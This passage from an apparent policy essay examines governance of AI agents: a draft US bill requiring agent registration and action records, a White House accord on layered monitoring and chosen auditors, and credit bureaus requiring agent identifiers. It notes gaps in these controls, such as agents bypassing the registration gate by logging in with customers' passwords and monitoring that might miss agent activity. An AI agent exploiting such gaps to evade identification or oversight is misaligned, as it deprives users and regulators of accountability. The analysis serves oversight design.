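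*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office, is mainly intended to promote competition. It would give people the right to send an agent of their choice to large online platforms, which would have to admit it through a separate interface on fair terms. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers and includes personal finance among the services covered, so the biggest banks might have to admit outside agents that they now block.

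In exchange, the company that offers an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent used such an interface. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties. No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a company from the register for violations, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. NIST would have 180 days to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity, revoking its authority and creating auditable records.

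This resembles the certificate system more than the CAT. Platforms could turn away unregistered agents, so a company that wanted its agent to reach 50 million customers would have a strong commercial reason to register it. The separate entrance also matters, because an agent that uses it identifies itself as an agent. This entrance is similar to the agent channels that Chan and colleagues proposed.

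But the gate would be weaker than Chrome's. Under the draft, the FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves, and the agency or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, which removes one conflict of interest, but it could still depend on fees from the industry as a whole. The FTC could remove a provider from the register but could not forbid platforms to admit its agents, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. An agent could also bypass the gate by logging in with the customer's password, as many do now.

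Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that the draft bill depends on conditions that do not yet exist, such as consumers being able to understand what their agents do. A real-time record of several hundred tool calls may be of little use to someone booking a hotel room. The user could also tell the agent to delete records, which protects her privacy but could leave a shop or bank with only its own records in a dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised.

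The bill would not help the loan applicant. It covers agents that consumers send to platforms, but the bank's onboarding agent works for the bank and assesses her, so she would have no right to its records.

Its prospects are poor for now. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked one of Sen. Mark Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Another bill in his package, the Secure AI Development Act, would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). For incidents, it proposes only voluntary reporting, modelled on aviation, so it would require less of AI companies after deployment than NHTSA requires of carmakers.

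### Auditors the companies choose

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control: the company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

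The promise of an outside auditor addresses a weakness, since Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products in their index. But the accord sets no common test and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own, and the companies will meet to agree on best practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

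The accord has no counterpart to the suspension of Cruise's permits. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed a quarter of its agents' activity, the company would have to fix the problem, but nobody could order it to stop in the meantime. Public embarrassment might be enough for companies this prominent, provided the public heard about the problem. When METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, OpenAI could redact the published summary.

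The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops. Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits from 2028. Companies covered by a state law have a deadline, which the accord does not set, although Illinois could postpone its deadline as the EU did. How much the audits help people like the loan applicant will depend on whose records the auditors examine. An audit of a model developer's safety procedures would not reveal which credit file a bank's agent had read. NHTSA's order avoided that gap by covering companies that operate automated vehicles as well as those that make them.

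### Who could turn an agent away

A service that agents depend on may be able to do for their operators what Chrome did for certificate authorities. Suppose an agent brings its operator a benefit of *V* a month, a fraction *g* of that benefit depends on services that refuse unidentified agents, and adding an identifier costs *C*. The operator recovers the cost in

*C* / (*g* × *V*) months.

If the bank's onboarding agent is worth $40,000 a month and every service it needs requires an identifier, the bank recovers the identifier's $120,000 cost in three months. If only 5% of the benefit depends on services that require one, recovery takes five years, and the bank probably wouldn't bother. A few indispensable services could therefore greatly increase adoption by requiring identifiers, though a single website that did so would have very little effect.

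Credit bureaus are well placed to make agents identify themselves. An agent that rates borrowers needs credit files, and lenders get these through accounts and contracts, not through a public website where an agent can pass for a customer. US law already requires bureaus to make reasonable efforts to verify who is asking for a report and why. A bureau could also require in its contracts that any request from an agent carry an identifier, and close the account of a lender that broke the rule.

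This would affect even a small online lender that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because it needs credit files whatever model it uses. The lender could still claim that a person had made the requests. But that claim would be easy to challenge if it had only three employees and sent thousands of requests a day, and lying would put its access to credit files at risk.

A bureau has little reason to do this alone. It earns money from the requests, it bears little of the harm from a wrong rating, and a lender it refused could buy the file from a competitor. Google could impose its rule on certificates partly because false ones threatened its own users. The bureaus would probably act only if they agreed to do so together, which competition law might complicate, or if a regulator required all of them to. The regulator could start as Google did, by withdrawing a privilege from unidentified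 agents, such as bulk requests, before refusing them altogether.

Putting an identifier on each request would still not make the lender keep a usable record of what the agent did next. The bureau or its regulator would also have to require such records as a condition of access and send someone to check them.
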